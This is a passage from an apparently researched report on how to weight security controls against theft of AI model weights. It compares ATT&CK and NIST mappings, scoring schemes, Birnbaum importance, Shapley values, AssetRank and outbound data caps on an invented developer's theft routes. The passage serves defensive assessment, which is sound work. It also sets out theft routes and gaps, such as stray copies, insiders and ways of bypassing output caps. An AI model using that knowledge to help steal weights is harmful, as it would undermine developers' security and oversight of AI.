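| Control enhancements | The mapping stops at whole controls | Stronger or more specific versions of a control |

In the invented model, personnel vetting would have no rows, so any score that counts rows would give it zero. But vetting is one of three entry barriers that must all hold if the developer relies on keeping attackers out of the protected store.

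The mapping excludes control enhancements, which are NIST's optional additions to a basic control. SC-7, the control for boundary protection, has an enhancement specifically for preventing exfiltration. Because the mapping includes only the basic SC-7 control, a developer with an ordinary firewall and one with a hardware limit on outgoing data would get credit for the same rows.

The tables do not always follow the stated scope. The scope page uses incident monitoring (IR-5) as its example of a control to leave out, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Incident Response Capability Group*, part of the mapping for ATT&CK version 12.1, pairs IR-5 with a technique for hiding emails. An assessor should therefore check the rows as well as the stated scope.

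### Protection values in US government schemes

A score can reflect how well a control works as well as how many techniques it addresses. The US government's .govCAR programme, which reviewed agencies' cyber defences, developed a method for this. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, later used it. Analysts rate how well a control protects against each technique, detects it and helps respond to it, then add up the ratings to get the control's protection value.

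FedRAMP originally used a threat framework from the National Security Agency. By February 2022 it had switched to ATT&CK version 8.2 and was asking for comments on the revised method, as Edwards (2022) reported in *FedRAMP Seeks Comments on Threat-Based Scoring Approach to Authorizations*. In the first of three phases, its analysts scored every NIST control in FedRAMP's High baseline, the list for its most sensitive systems. In the other two, assessors examine how well a particular service implements the controls and then draw up its risk profile. FedRAMP hoped this would help agencies and cloud providers prioritize the most effective controls.

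Separate ratings for protection, detection and response improve on a single tick, since recording an attack is different from blocking it. But adding the ratings up favours controls that address many techniques. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 3, a monitoring tool scores 1 for detecting each of 40 techniques, while an outbound data limit scores 3 for protecting against each of four ways to exfiltrate data. The tool would total 40 and the limit 12. That ranking may be sensible for a cloud service facing many attackers with different aims. For model weights, however, the limit could be the only control that still prevents theft once an attacker has got past all the others.

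GovRAMP, a US programme that assesses cloud providers for public-sector buyers, uses protection values in its Security Snapshot, which gives buyers an early score for a provider's security. NIST's catalogue and ATT&CK inform the control values. For its Core status, GovRAMP checks 60 basic NIST controls, chosen and prioritised with the help of ATT&CK. GovRAMP gives no values for individual controls in its explanation of these schemes, so readers cannot compare their weights.

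GovRAMP uses threat information to choose a shortlist of controls for Core status, so a modest error in a control's value matters only if it moves the control on or off the list. In the Snapshot, any error in a value can change the score. An assessor of model-weight security could therefore adopt the shortlist approach with less evidence than scoring would require, for example to decide which controls to examine first.

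### What a large mapping gives most credit

Rahman and Williams tested how much of ATT&CK the NIST controls cover. They combined the Center's mapping for ATT&CK version 10 with ATT&CK's records of 669 adversaries (125 criminal groups and 544 malicious programs). Their data contained 298 controls and 188 techniques.

Only 101 of the 298 controls mitigated any technique, and 53 of the 188 techniques had no control. Many of the uncovered techniques involve looking around a system after breaking in. The most widely used of them, gathering information about the system, appeared in the records of 42% of adversaries.

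The number of techniques each control mitigated varied widely. System monitoring mitigated 120, secure configuration settings 111 and access enforcement 91, while the median among the 101 controls was six. Rahman and Williams calculated six main measures for each control, including the number of techniques it mitigates, the share of adversaries it affects and how many alternatives it has. They clustered controls with similar results and picked out 20 that an organisation starting from nothing should adopt first. These 20 mitigated 134 techniques, and on average 72% of the techniques used by 98% of the adversaries.

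The 20 controls cover all but one of the 135 techniques that any control covers. A developer may still need the other 81, even though they add only one more technique, because the mapping does not show that one control is enough to stop a technique. Rahman and Williams give the example of unsecured credentials, a technique with 35 mitigating controls, and think it may take several of these together to stop it. But their redundancy measure counts the same controls as alternatives to one another, so a high score could mean either that a control has many substitutes or that it belongs to a large set in which each control is necessary.

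One of their measures goes some way towards considering how attacks fit together. It defines a technique's risk as its likelihood multiplied by its severity. Likelihood is the share of adversaries that use the technique, and severity depends on the tactics with which adversaries combine it:

**Severity = C × e^(−h/8)**

Here *C* is the number of tactics whose techniques appear alongside the technique being scored, and *h* is the average chance that a given combination does not occur. In the paper's example, adversaries use a command-line technique alongside techniques from four tactics, each half the time, so the command-line technique's severity is 4 × e^(−0.5/8), or about 3.76. A control's score is the total risk of all the techniques it mitigates.

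Since *h* cannot exceed 1, it can reduce severity by at most 12%, so severity is close to a simple count of tactics. The count also comes from records of which techniques each adversary group has used, which don't show whether one technique led to another. For example, a group that sends phishing emails in one operation and buys passwords for another has used both techniques, even if no route contains both.

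Since the study, ATT&CK has grown from 188 techniques to 227, and the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the division of the "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". One of the study's measures averages a control's coverage over all the tactics, so splitting a tactic can change the result even if neither the control nor the attackers have changed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mappings Explorer* has also offered NIST tables for several ATT&CK versions up to 14.1, four versions later than the one in the study. Rahman and Williams published their data and code so that others could repeat the analysis with newer tables. Until someone does, the precise figures describe the 2022 catalogue, although the warning about what a row means still applies.

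### A choke-point score without a route map

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also published a method for ranking the techniques themselves. A summary of the *Top ATT&CK Techniques* method from Picus Security, a company that adopted it, describes three components:

- Prevalence measures how often attackers use a technique, with an adjustment for how recently they used it.
- The choke-point component gives more weight to a technique when threat reports show many others directly before and after it.
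- Actionability gives more weight to a technique when defenders have more public ways to detect or mitigate it.

Each of the three components has its own algorithm, and the overall score weights them differently. Microsoft, a partner in the project, reports that the prevalence data covered 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021. The method also produced a separate list for ransomware, based on a study of 22 attacks.

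The choke-point component is the closest of the three to path-based weighting, so it is worth trying on the invented model. A plain tally of the steps directly before and after each one, which is simpler than the Center's full algorithm, gives these results:

| Step | Steps directly before | Steps directly after | Tally | Routes that need this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray copy taken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
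| Credential, supplier or insider route opened (each) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight interface beaten | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Outbound limit beaten | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The interface and the outbound limit are on the same three routes, so an attacker who beats one still has to beat the other. But the interface scores 4 and the limit scores 1, because the tally includes only immediate neighbours. The stray copy scores zero, although taking it completes a theft by itself and accounts for most of the model's total risk. Drawing its route in more detail would change its score without making the theft easier or harder.

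The Center's component is meant to find techniques that link many attacks across many organisations, which helps a company that does not know how its next attacker will behave. An assessor with a map of one developer can instead count the theft routes directly. Microsoft suggested a similar improvement, in which software would predict an attacker's viable paths and build an attack graph from them.

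Actionability is even less suitable as part of a control weight. CrowdStrike, a security company that sponsored the project, gives the example of an attacker using stolen credentials, which scores highly because defenders can immediately lock the account or reset the password. Malicious traffic hidden in ordinary encrypted web connections scores low because defenders have trouble inspecting it. The scores are a good guide to where effort will bring quick results, but an assessor who used them to measure the importance of gaps would give the least weight to the attacks that are hardest to stop.

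### SAFE-AI and the exposure of models

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), a MITRE report, applies the mapping approach to AI. It identifies 100 NIST controls that may need special attention when a system includes AI. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls separately for four parts of the system: the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the models and the data. It also describes the risk that would remain and suggests questions for assessors to ask system owners.

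Theft of model weights falls under the threat of "model exposure", since "loss of models" in the report means their destruction or corruption. The model-exposure row contains 15 different controls. Four of them (access enforcement, least privilege, rules on using external systems and protection of information in shared resources) apply to all four parts of the system. Dividing controls by part of the system helps find partial gaps. For example, a developer might restrict access to the weights but be careless about who administers the platform that runs them.

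The model-exposure row is less helpful for the last step of a theft. Its text recommends strict access controls, especially to prevent exfiltration, but its control lists omit boundary protection and information flow enforcement, the NIST controls that most directly govern what may leave a network. The report lists both under other threats, so an assessor who copied only this row would miss the NIST control closest to the outbound limit, which is a choke point in the invented model.

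Kressel and colleagues wrote for people securing AI-enabled systems in general, and expected most organisations to acquire large language models rather than train them. They warn that access controls do not address insider threats, which they cover under a separate heading. The report is a useful source of candidate controls for the theft routes a developer faces, but it does not weight those controls.

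### How well the catalogues fit model-weight theft

Developers and governments already use ATT&CK, so an assessor will probably see it in their documents. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, named it as a tool for threat modelling. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, used it to classify attackers who had misused AI in their operations. Their findings challenge the assumption that the range of techniques an attacker uses shows how dangerous they are. The paper covers AI misuse rather than model theft, but this finding is another reason to be careful with technique counts.

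Counting blocked attack steps ignores that some steps are substitutes and others depend on each other. Suppose an attacker knows ten ways to steal a password, and a developer blocks nine of them. The developer scores 90% for coverage, but the attacker can still use the tenth. If a theft requires three steps in sequence, a developer who blocks one of them scores only 33%, even though that prevents the theft. CrowdStrike calls trying to cover the entire ATT&CK matrix "ATT&CK bingo", and warns that filling in every box doesn't necessarily improve security.

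Researchers have tried to restore some of the missing structure. *A Proactive Decoy Selection Scheme for Cyber Deception using MITRE ATT&CK*, a 2024 paper on placing decoys, links ATT&CK techniques into an attack graph by adding the conditions an attacker must meet before using each one, including techniques that need several conditions at once. *How hard can it be?* (2024) analyses recorded attack campaigns with attack trees. It avoids counting a general technique and its sub-techniques twice, and gives a technique different values depending on the tactic it serves. The use of stolen domain accounts gets an index of 2.037 for initial access and 2.813 for gaining privileges, where attackers have a more frequent record of success with it. Both methods preserve information that a simple count loses, but the assessor still has to add where a particular developer keeps its copies of the model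 weights.

How often attackers use a technique is also a poor guide to how a thief would take model weights. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) found that 60 of 594 catalogued techniques accounted for 66.2% of mentions in threat reports. A company worried about ordinary criminals might reasonably concentrate on those 60. But reports contain only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to describe, so they probably omit the best methods of states, particularly those of OC5 attackers.

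A technique may be missing from reports because attackers don't use it or because nobody has caught them using it. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) found that a third of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques did not appear in any of its sources during the study period. These figures don't show which explanation applies. An assessor considering SL1 could give considerable weight to how often a technique is reported, but at SL5 it would be risky to lower a control's weight just because nobody has publicly reported the attack it prevents.

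The available frequencies also come mostly from attackers with goals other than model theft. The top two techniques on the Center's ransomware list are encrypting the victim's data and preventing its recovery, and a thief who wants to copy a model unnoticed needs neither. Other techniques on the list, such as running commands and disguising malicious files, could be part of either crime.

*ISADM* (2025), a threat-modelling method, offers a partial remedy by multiplying a technique's frequency by its impact, so a rare attack with terrible consequences can rank alongside common ones. However, an attack with no recorded uses still scores zero, however large its impact.

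*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, recommends combining evidence with theory. It gives high priority to attacks that could work against the system and have already happened elsewhere. Attacks that could work but have not been seen get medium priority, and the team is asked to consider their impact carefully. For model weights, an assessor might reasonably raise the priority of these unseen attacks when the developer faces state attackers, because secrecy makes the absence of sightings less reassuring.

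Catalogues built around computer intrusions also contain little about bribing an engineer or entering a building. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has begun to address this with a public collection of techniques that insiders have used in organisations. Its researchers are now studying how to tell when harmless-looking actions, such as compressing files into an archive, are part of an insider's attack. This work will help an assessor map what a corrupt employee does on the network, but not estimate how likely the employee is to accept a bribe.

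RAND considered ATT&CK for its work on model weights but drew up its own taxonomy, whose attack vectors include human and physical routes. These vectors are much broader than ATT&CK's techniques, so they are easier to survey but harder to connect with specific technical controls. After checking the diagram against RAND's list, an assessor can use ATT&CK and ATLAS to describe the technical steps in more detail.

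### Linking controls to a drawn route

The catalogues remain useful because they save work and make an assessor's choices visible. Anyone can look up the same technique, see which controls the Center assigned to it and object to a particular row. An assessor who starts from a private list has to defend every match alone. Shared tables can still be wrong. Jon Baker, then the Center's research director, describes mappings as "often error prone and difficult to maintain" in Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls*. Different assessors may also map the same step differently.

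Schechter and colleagues show how to combine a mapping with an attack tree, using the example of a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes. The team draws how data moves through the system, identifies the critical parts and builds a tree of attacks on them. It then matches the attacks to ATT&CK techniques, checks its existing defences and looks up further controls. An assessor of model-weight security can work in the same order, deriving the routes from the developer's layout and using the catalogue only to help label them.

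For the invented model, the labels might look like this:

| Step | Closest catalogue technique | NIST control to examine | What the assessor has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray copy taken | ML Artifact Collection (ATLAS) | Protection of information at rest | An inventory of copies and who can reach them |
| Credential obtained | Brute Force, Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK) | Limit on failed logins, least privilege | Whether any one control is enough alone |
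| Supplier code compromised | ML Supply Chain Compromise (ATLAS) | Supply chain controls | Which suppliers' code can reach the weights |
| Insider recruited | None close | Personnel security, outside the mapping's scope | Vetting records, and rules on approval by a second person |
| Weight interface beaten | Full ML Model Access (ATLAS) | Access enforcement | Tests of how well the interface resists copying |
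| Outbound limit beaten | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (ATLAS) | Boundary protection | The actual limit and the size of the weights |

The assessor then removes controls that the developer lacks or has installed off the route. The assessor decides whether each remaining control can stop the step alone or needs the others, and estimates the barrier's failure probability using evidence about the developer, not the number of rows in the mapping. If a step has no suitable technique, as with the recruited insider, the assessor gives it a plain name and keeps it on the diagram.

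Looking up a control in the mapping and checking every attack step where it appears can reveal shared weaknesses. For example, if least privilege protects both the weight interface and the settings of the outbound limit, the assessor should not treat failures of the interface and the limit as independent.

Each link should include the catalogue version, the reason for the match and the part of the developer's system it applies to. The version matters because MITRE renames, splits and adds techniques, so a link that was accurate in one release may point to the wrong step in the next. The part of the system matters at least as much, because a control that is strong in one place and weak in another has to appear on the diagram as two barriers with different failure probabilities.

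## Calculating how much each control counts

Once the barriers are on the diagram and the controls are matched to them, the assessor can calculate control weights. Several formulas do this, and they can give very different weights for the same diagram, as they do for the invented developer's. That diagram has six barriers and four minimal attack sets. The stray-copy control forms one set by itself. Each of the other three sets combines an entry barrier (credential protection, supplier vetting or personnel vetting) with the weight interface and the outbound limit.

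### Counting routes

The simplest formula takes the number of minimal attack sets that contain each barrier and divides it by the total for all barriers. The interface and the outbound limit each appear in three sets, and the other four barriers appear in one each, for a total of ten. The interface and the outbound limit therefore get 30% each, and the others get 10% each.

Route counting needs no probabilities, anyone can check it by hand, and it gives more weight to controls at choke points. But it doesn't account for how many other barriers stand on the same route. It ranks the stray-copy control joint last with personnel vetting, even though an attacker who gets past vetting still has to beat the interface and the outbound limit, while one who gets past the stray-copy control has the model weights.

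The count also depends on how finely the assessor divides the routes. Suppose the assessor replaces credential protection with two barriers, an email filter against phishing and a limit on password guesses, each with its own route. The total rises to 13 and the stray-copy control's share falls to about 8%, although the stray copy hasn't changed.

One repair is to give each route one point and divide it equally among the route's barriers. The stray-copy control gets a whole point, and the interface and the limit each get a third of a point from each of three routes, so all three controls tie at 25%. This is an improvement, but the tie still understates the difference between a barrier that is alone on its route and one that shares its routes with two others.

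Another fix is to count each route by its chance of success. The stray-copy route counts for 0.05, and the three routes through the interface and the limit count for 0.012 together, which gives the stray-copy control 58% of the total. However, this method gives a control a smaller share the better it works. If the developer improved the stray-copy control until it failed only once in a thousand operations, its share would drop below 3%, even though losing it would still let an attacker steal the weights.

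### Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers have long had to work out which part of a machine matters most to the whole. One of their standard measures, Birnbaum importance, is the change in the chance of overall failure per unit change in one part's failure probability. For theft it is:

**Importance of a barrier = chance of theft if the barrier always fails − chance of theft if it never fails**

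The two definitions agree because, when barriers fail independently, the chance of theft rises linearly as any one barrier's probability of failure goes from 0 to 1.

If the stray-copy control always fails, theft is certain. If it never fails, only the routes into the protected store remain, and they succeed 0.992% of the time. The importance of the control is 1 − 0.00992, or 0.990. For the outbound limit, the same calculation gives:

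- limit always fails: 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.496 × 0.2) = 0.144
- limit never fails: 0.05, from the stray copy alone
- importance: 0.144 − 0.05 = 0.094

The interface comes out at 0.047, credential protection at 0.014, supplier vetting at 0.012 and personnel vetting at 0.011.

An assessor can use these control weights to calculate how much a partial gap adds to the risk of theft. Suppose the assessor finds that the outbound limit leaves out one network connection, and so raises the limit's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.3. Multiplying this increase by the limit's importance, 0.2 × 0.094, adds about 0.019 to the chance of theft, which rises from 5.9% to 7.8%. The multiplication is exact for one gap at a time, but several gaps on the same route need a joint calculation.

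A barrier's importance depends on everything around it, not on its own strength. The limit counts for twice as much as the interface because the interface is twice as likely to fail, so the limit more often has to stop the attacker alone. Using importance to guide spending can be misleading, because making a barrier perfect reduces the probability of theft by its importance times its current failure probability. That is 0.094 × 0.1 for the limit and 0.047 × 0.2 for the interface, both 0.0094, so the two improvements are worth the same even though the limit has twice the weight.

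Birnbaum importance can also reveal a barrier missing from the checklist, such as protection of an administrator account that controls both the interface and the outbound limit. If the assessor adds this protection to the diagram, its importance is 0.95 × 0.496 × 0.98, or about 0.46, nearly five times that of the outbound limit.

The drawback is that every result depends on estimated failure probabilities, and some of those estimates will be poor.

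### The Shapley value

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the barriers and the gain is blocking every route. In the calculation, a developer with no protection installs the six barriers one at a time, in random order, and each works perfectly once installed. The barrier that closes the last open route gets the credit. A barrier's Shapley value is its average contribution to blocking all the routes, which equals the share of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

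The six barriers can be added in 720 different orders. The stray-copy control closes the last route in 492 of them, the interface and the limit in 96 each, and each entry barrier in only 12. An entry barrier closes the last route only when the stray-copy control and the other two entry barriers are already in place and the interface and the limit are not.

| Barrier | Route counting | Birnbaum importance | Shapley value |
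|---|---|---|---|
| Stray-copy control | 10% | 0.990 | 0.683 |
| Outbound limit | 30% | 0.094 | 0.133 |
| Weight interface | 30% | 0.047 | 0.133 |
| Credential protection | 10% | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Supplier vetting | 10% | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Personnel vetting | 10% | 0.011 | 0.017 |

The Birnbaum figures do not add up to 1, so only their order and ratios can be compared with the other columns. The stray-copy control ranks first by a wide margin on both Birnbaum importance and the Shapley value. A control that is the only barrier on a route should have a high control weight even if it blocks few routes, and a count of routes cannot show this.

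The Shapley value can be calculated from the diagram alone, so it is useful when the assessor has no good evidence for failure probabilities. But it treats strong and weak barriers alike. The interface and the limit get equal values, and so do the three entry barriers, even though credential protection fails three times as often as personnel vetting. An assessor with reasonable estimates should probably use Birnbaum importance and keep the Shapley value as a check. If the two measures rank the controls differently, the difference comes from the probabilities, so those estimates are worth rechecking.

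### Encrypting the stray copy

Suppose the developer encrypts any copy of the model weights outside the protected store and keeps the keys on a separate system. The attacker now has to find a copy and get the key, and the chance of getting past the encryption is 0.1. The stray-copy route then succeeds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the time, and the total chance of theft falls from 5.9% to 1.5%.

| Barrier | Importance without encryption | Importance with encryption |
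|---|---|---|
| Stray-copy control | 0.990 | 0.099 |
| Encryption with separate keys | not present | 0.050 |
| Outbound limit | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Weight interface | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Credential protection | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Supplier vetting | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Personnel vetting | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The stray-copy control has not changed, but its control weight is a tenth of what it was and almost equal to the outbound limit's. The Shapley values move in the same direction but by less, with the stray-copy control falling from 0.683 to 0.257 and the limit rising from 0.133 to 0.207. Under route counting, the stray-copy control's share only falls from 10% to 9%, because the diagram still has four routes.

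This result depends on the keys being stored separately from the copy. If both are on the same server, an attacker who finds the copy will also find the keys, and the control weight should go back to about 0.99.

RAND's SL3 requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. Before encryption, the stray-copy route had only one barrier of any kind, so this rule would have flagged it without any calculation.

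### Fixed or system-specific control weights

The right weight for the stray-copy control differs tenfold between a developer that encrypts stray copies and one that doesn't, so a table that gives every developer the same fixed weights can't be right for both. A fixed table would still let developers know in advance what an assessor will value, put their scores on the same scale, and let anyone explain a result without sharing a map of theft routes.

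System-specific control weights avoid this error but have other problems. They change whenever the developer adds or removes a control, so this year's score may not be comparable with last year's. They also give developers an incentive to claim extra barriers, because a serious gap counts for less if a second barrier stands behind it. An assessor should ask for evidence that a barrier works before letting it reduce another control's weight.

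RAND faced a similar choice when it designed its security levels. It warns that an organisation can follow a very flexible framework and still be insecure, while a very prescriptive one can distract an organisation from its particular needs. RAND leaned towards prescription but left room for adjustment.

The same compromise could work for control weights. An assessor could fix the formula and publish control weights for a reference design at each security level, then recalculate them where a developer's system clearly differs. Reference designs could be based on the five places where developers keep model weights, from training systems to customers' premises. The assessor would then report two scores, one based on the reference design and one on the developer's own layout, and a large difference would need an explanation.

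### AssetRank

The formulas so far suit a diagram with a dozen or so barriers, but corporate networks can have thousands of machines. *Identifying Critical Attack Assets in Dependency Attack Graphs*, by Sawilla and Ou, presents AssetRank, which is designed for graphs of networks that large. AssetRank extends PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. PageRank ranks a page highly if many pages link to it, or if a few important ones do.

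AssetRank starts from the attacker's goal and passes value down to what the goal depends on. At an OR node it divides the value among the conditions, and at an AND node it gives each condition the full value. In Sawilla and Ou's small example, the attacker needs two privileges. The first requires exploiting two software flaws together, and the second requires exploiting either of two others. Each flaw in the AND pair gets a value of 0.164, and each flaw in the OR pair gets 0.082. This fits what a defender would gain, since fixing either flaw in the AND pair is enough to block the goal, while a defender working on the OR pair would have to fix both.

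The method also accounts for how difficult each attack is. Sawilla and Ou used public vulnerability data to give each flaw a chance of successful exploitation: 1% if nobody had shown that an attack works, 40% if a demonstration existed, 80% for a working tool and 99% for the most mature attacks. At an OR node, easier options receive more of the value. A setting called damping covers attacks outside the graph. If an attacker could probably trick a user into revealing a password, the flaws on that user's computer matter less, because the attacker may not need them.

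A simplified version that passes value down once, without damping, is easy to apply to the invented developer before it adds encryption. The stray-copy route has a 0.05 chance of success, and the easiest route through the protected store, using a stolen credential, has a 0.006 chance. The stray copy therefore receives 0.05 / 0.056 of the value, or 89%. The interface and the limit each receive the full remaining 11%, and the three entry barriers divide another 11% in proportion to their failure probabilities. The resulting ranking is close to the ranking by Birnbaum importance, except that the interface and the limit tie.

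The two methods give different results when a barrier is strong. In one of Sawilla and Ou's experiments, an attacker could enter a protected part of a network through either of two machines, and the flaw on each ranked at 0.032. When the researchers made one flaw much harder to exploit, its rank fell to 0.013 and the other's rose to 0.045. This shift helps an administrator choose which flaw to patch, because attackers will prefer the easier machine. AssetRank is less useful for deciding how much a control that already works is worth. If the stray-copy control failed only once in a thousand operations, its share in the simplified calculation would fall from 89% to 14%, while its Birnbaum importance would stay at 0.990.

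Sawilla and Ou checked their results mainly against human judgement. AssetRank ranked two hypothetical flaws highest in a network adapted from a real industrial control system. A person would pick the same two after studying the network's graph, which had 129 nodes and 185 dependencies, for a long time. The comparison shows that the ranking is sensible, but it doesn't test whether real attackers would use those flaws.

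### The cheapest set of repairs

Minimum-cost hardening looks for the least expensive set of changes that closes every route. It produces a list of repairs rather than a control weight for each barrier, and that list can differ considerably from a ranking of barriers by weight.

The greedy method of Jha and colleagues is route counting, repeated after each pick. For the invented developer before encryption, the first count ties the interface and the limit. Choosing either removes three of the four sets. Only the stray copy is left, so the stray-copy control comes next and completes the cut. A single count ranked this control joint last, but the second count shows that it is indispensable.

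The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest cut, but Jha and colleagues prove a bound on how far off it can be. If no barrier appears in more than *d* attack sets, the cut it finds is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*d* times the smallest possible size. Here *d* is 3, so the bound is about 1.83. In this case the method did find a smallest cut, which has two barriers.

Security measures rarely match attack steps one for one, since a software update may remove several steps and a single step may have several possible remedies. Jha and colleagues therefore work in two stages, first choosing the attack steps to eliminate and then looking for a small set of measures that eliminates them. It is easier to test whether a plan the developer already has closes every route. A program deletes the steps that the plan blocks and checks whether the attacker can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional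 to the size of the graph.

This approach treats all measures as equally expensive. *Cost Minimization of the Attack Graph for Thwarting Network Attacks* extends it by giving each measure its own cost, and solves both stages together as a single set of equations with whole-number solutions. In *Minimum-cost network hardening using attack graphs*, Wang, Noel and Jajodia (2006) propose disabling only conditions that hold before an attack begins, such as a running service or a granted permission, because an administrator can switch each of these off independently. Earlier methods recommended removing attack steps, which an administrator may have no direct way to do.

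Costs can reverse the order of priority that control weights suggest. Suppose that making the stray-copy control fully reliable costs 2 units, the outbound limit 5, the interface 8 and each entry barrier 1. The cheapest way to block every theft route is to fix the stray-copy control and the three entry barriers, which costs 5 units. Fixing the outbound limit instead of the entry barriers would bring the total to 7. The cheapest plan therefore includes personnel vetting, even though that barrier has the lowest Birnbaum importance of all.

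That answer also shows the method's weakness. A cut treats each barrier as either open or closed, so the entry barriers are a sound choice only if the developer can close all three, and no amount of money makes personnel vetting fully reliable. Sawilla and Ou similarly argue that businesses can seldom remove every risk, so they need a ranking of the steps as well as a yes-or-no answer about which to block. An assessor should leave costs out of the control weights, because a gap that is expensive to fix is just as dangerous, and consider them only when advising on repairs.

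### When exact answers take too long

All these calculations get harder as the diagram grows. An exact Shapley value can require checking every combination of barriers. Six barriers have 64 combinations, 20 have about a million, and the 40 measures that RAND adds at SL3 would have about a trillion. The number of ways to choose controls within a budget also grows quickly. *Structured but Fragile* notes that exhaustive search is impractical for large graphs. In its example, a defender picking two controls out of four has six pairs to compare, but a defender picking 20 out of 40 would have about 138 billion combinations.

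A more realistic attacker makes the calculation harder in a different way. The invented attacker tries every route once, but a real one may fail at one barrier, try somewhere else and come back later. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) proves that when a graph mixes AND and OR, calculating the best result such an attacker can achieve is weakly NP-hard. No known method solves every case quickly, though "weakly" leaves open methods that are fast when the numbers are small. The problem is this hard even for a simple graph with one OR node over pairs of controls and at most two attempts at each control.

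Defenders who vary their behaviour create a similar problem. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) considers defenders who place detection at random so that attackers can't plan around it. Finding the attacker's best single route is then NP-hard, and so is finding the defender's best placement against an attacker who also varies routes.

Recent work mostly accepts approximate answers. The same paper restricts the calculation to a selected set of routes and placements and then expands the set. *SPEAR* (2025) searches for configuration changes that remove attack paths while keeping the connections that legitimate users need. At each step it favours changes that leave the fewest attack paths open, based on a limited set of paths because considering all of them may take too long. The thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory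 Security Hardening* shows that every problem it studies is computationally intractable, and uses mathematical optimisation, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error. Because the repair that the calculation ranks best may remove a permission that staff need, some of the thesis's methods ask an administrator about proposed changes as they go and try to keep the number of questions low.

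An assessor of model-weight security will rarely need such tools, since a diagram with a dozen barriers has only 4,096 combinations. For a larger diagram, random sampling is usually enough. A program can estimate Shapley values by drawing 10,000 random orders of installation and counting how often each barrier closes the last route. The standard error of each estimate would be at most 0.005, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the diagram.

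### How common choke points are

Data can help show whether a few controls account for most of the weight. The best-known figures come from XM Cyber, which sells attack path analysis. Cyentia Institute's *Visualizing the Value of Attack Path Choke Points for Prioritization* describes a 2023 study of millions of the company's attack path assessments. The typical organisation had about 11,000 security exposures that attackers could use. Only about 2%, or roughly 200, were on choke points. About a quarter of the choke points exposed at least 10% of the organisation's critical assets.

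This data comes from organisations that XM Cyber assessed using its own software to identify paths, and the finding supports the case for buying that software. The general pattern is still plausible, because networks tend to concentrate access in a few accounts and servers.

The figures are less helpful for deciding which gaps an assessor can ignore. Cyentia Institute defines a choke point by the number of paths that meet there, so a stray copy of the model weights reachable by only one path would fall among the 98% of exposures that are not choke points. Overlooking one isolated path may be a reasonable risk for a company with thousands of valuable files, but an AI developer whose main concern is one set of weights can have them stolen through that path.

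### Limits on outbound data

The outbound limit is the clearest example of a choke point in published guidance on model weights, because any weights stolen over a network have to pass through a small number of connections. Three published versions of the limit cover different things.

At SL3, RAND offers developers three ways to let staff work with the model weights. One is a narrow interface that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Another is an isolated room or network that no electronic device may leave. The third lets authorised users run any code, provided total output stays below a cap, for example 1% of the size of the weights per year. A developer can therefore satisfy this part of SL3 without capping output.

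At SL4, RAND applies a cap to every continuous output connection between the protected systems and the outside world, and requires hardware to enforce it, such as cables with limited data capacity. RAND gives 5% a year as an example and says that setting the right threshold needs more research. This limit is looser than the one at SL3, but the control is stronger because it covers every network connection.

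The physical limit in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers all data leaving a Weight Enclave. The draft calls for other controls where the necessary outputs are too large for a limit to work. Developers can free up room under the limit by processing results inside the enclave and sending out less, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

An assessor can turn a cap into a copying time and compare it with how long an attacker could keep going.

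| Version | What the cap covers | Example cap per year | Time to send a full copy | Time if the effective size is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | One of three interface options | 1% of model size | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4 | All continuous output connections | 5% of model size | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 draft | All outbound data flows from an enclave | No figure given | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |

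The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that model weights can be made far smaller than standard practice suggests, so an assessor should treat tenfold as a minimum. Even with tenfold compression, stealing the weights under the 5% cap would take two years. That is longer than the one-year operation RAND uses to define OC4, but an OC5 operation can last several years.

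An assessor should look for a cap on the total data sent out as well as on each user. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. For a model of 1 terabyte, one researcher would need more than 80 years to send out a full copy. All 50 accounts together could send 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, far above the 1% in RAND's other example.

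Several routes avoid the cap altogether:

- A stray copy outside the protected systems is already past the connections that the cap controls.
- Disks and stolen hardware need no network connection. A tighter cap may put more model weights on encrypted disks and make the controls on those disks more important.
- At SL3, staff may work through one of the two interface options that have no cap.
- Distillation, if the assessor counts it as theft, uses answers that the developer sends out legitimately.

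The cap's control weight should therefore reflect only the routes it covers. Its failure probability should include the chance that an attacker disables it, bypasses it or waits it out.

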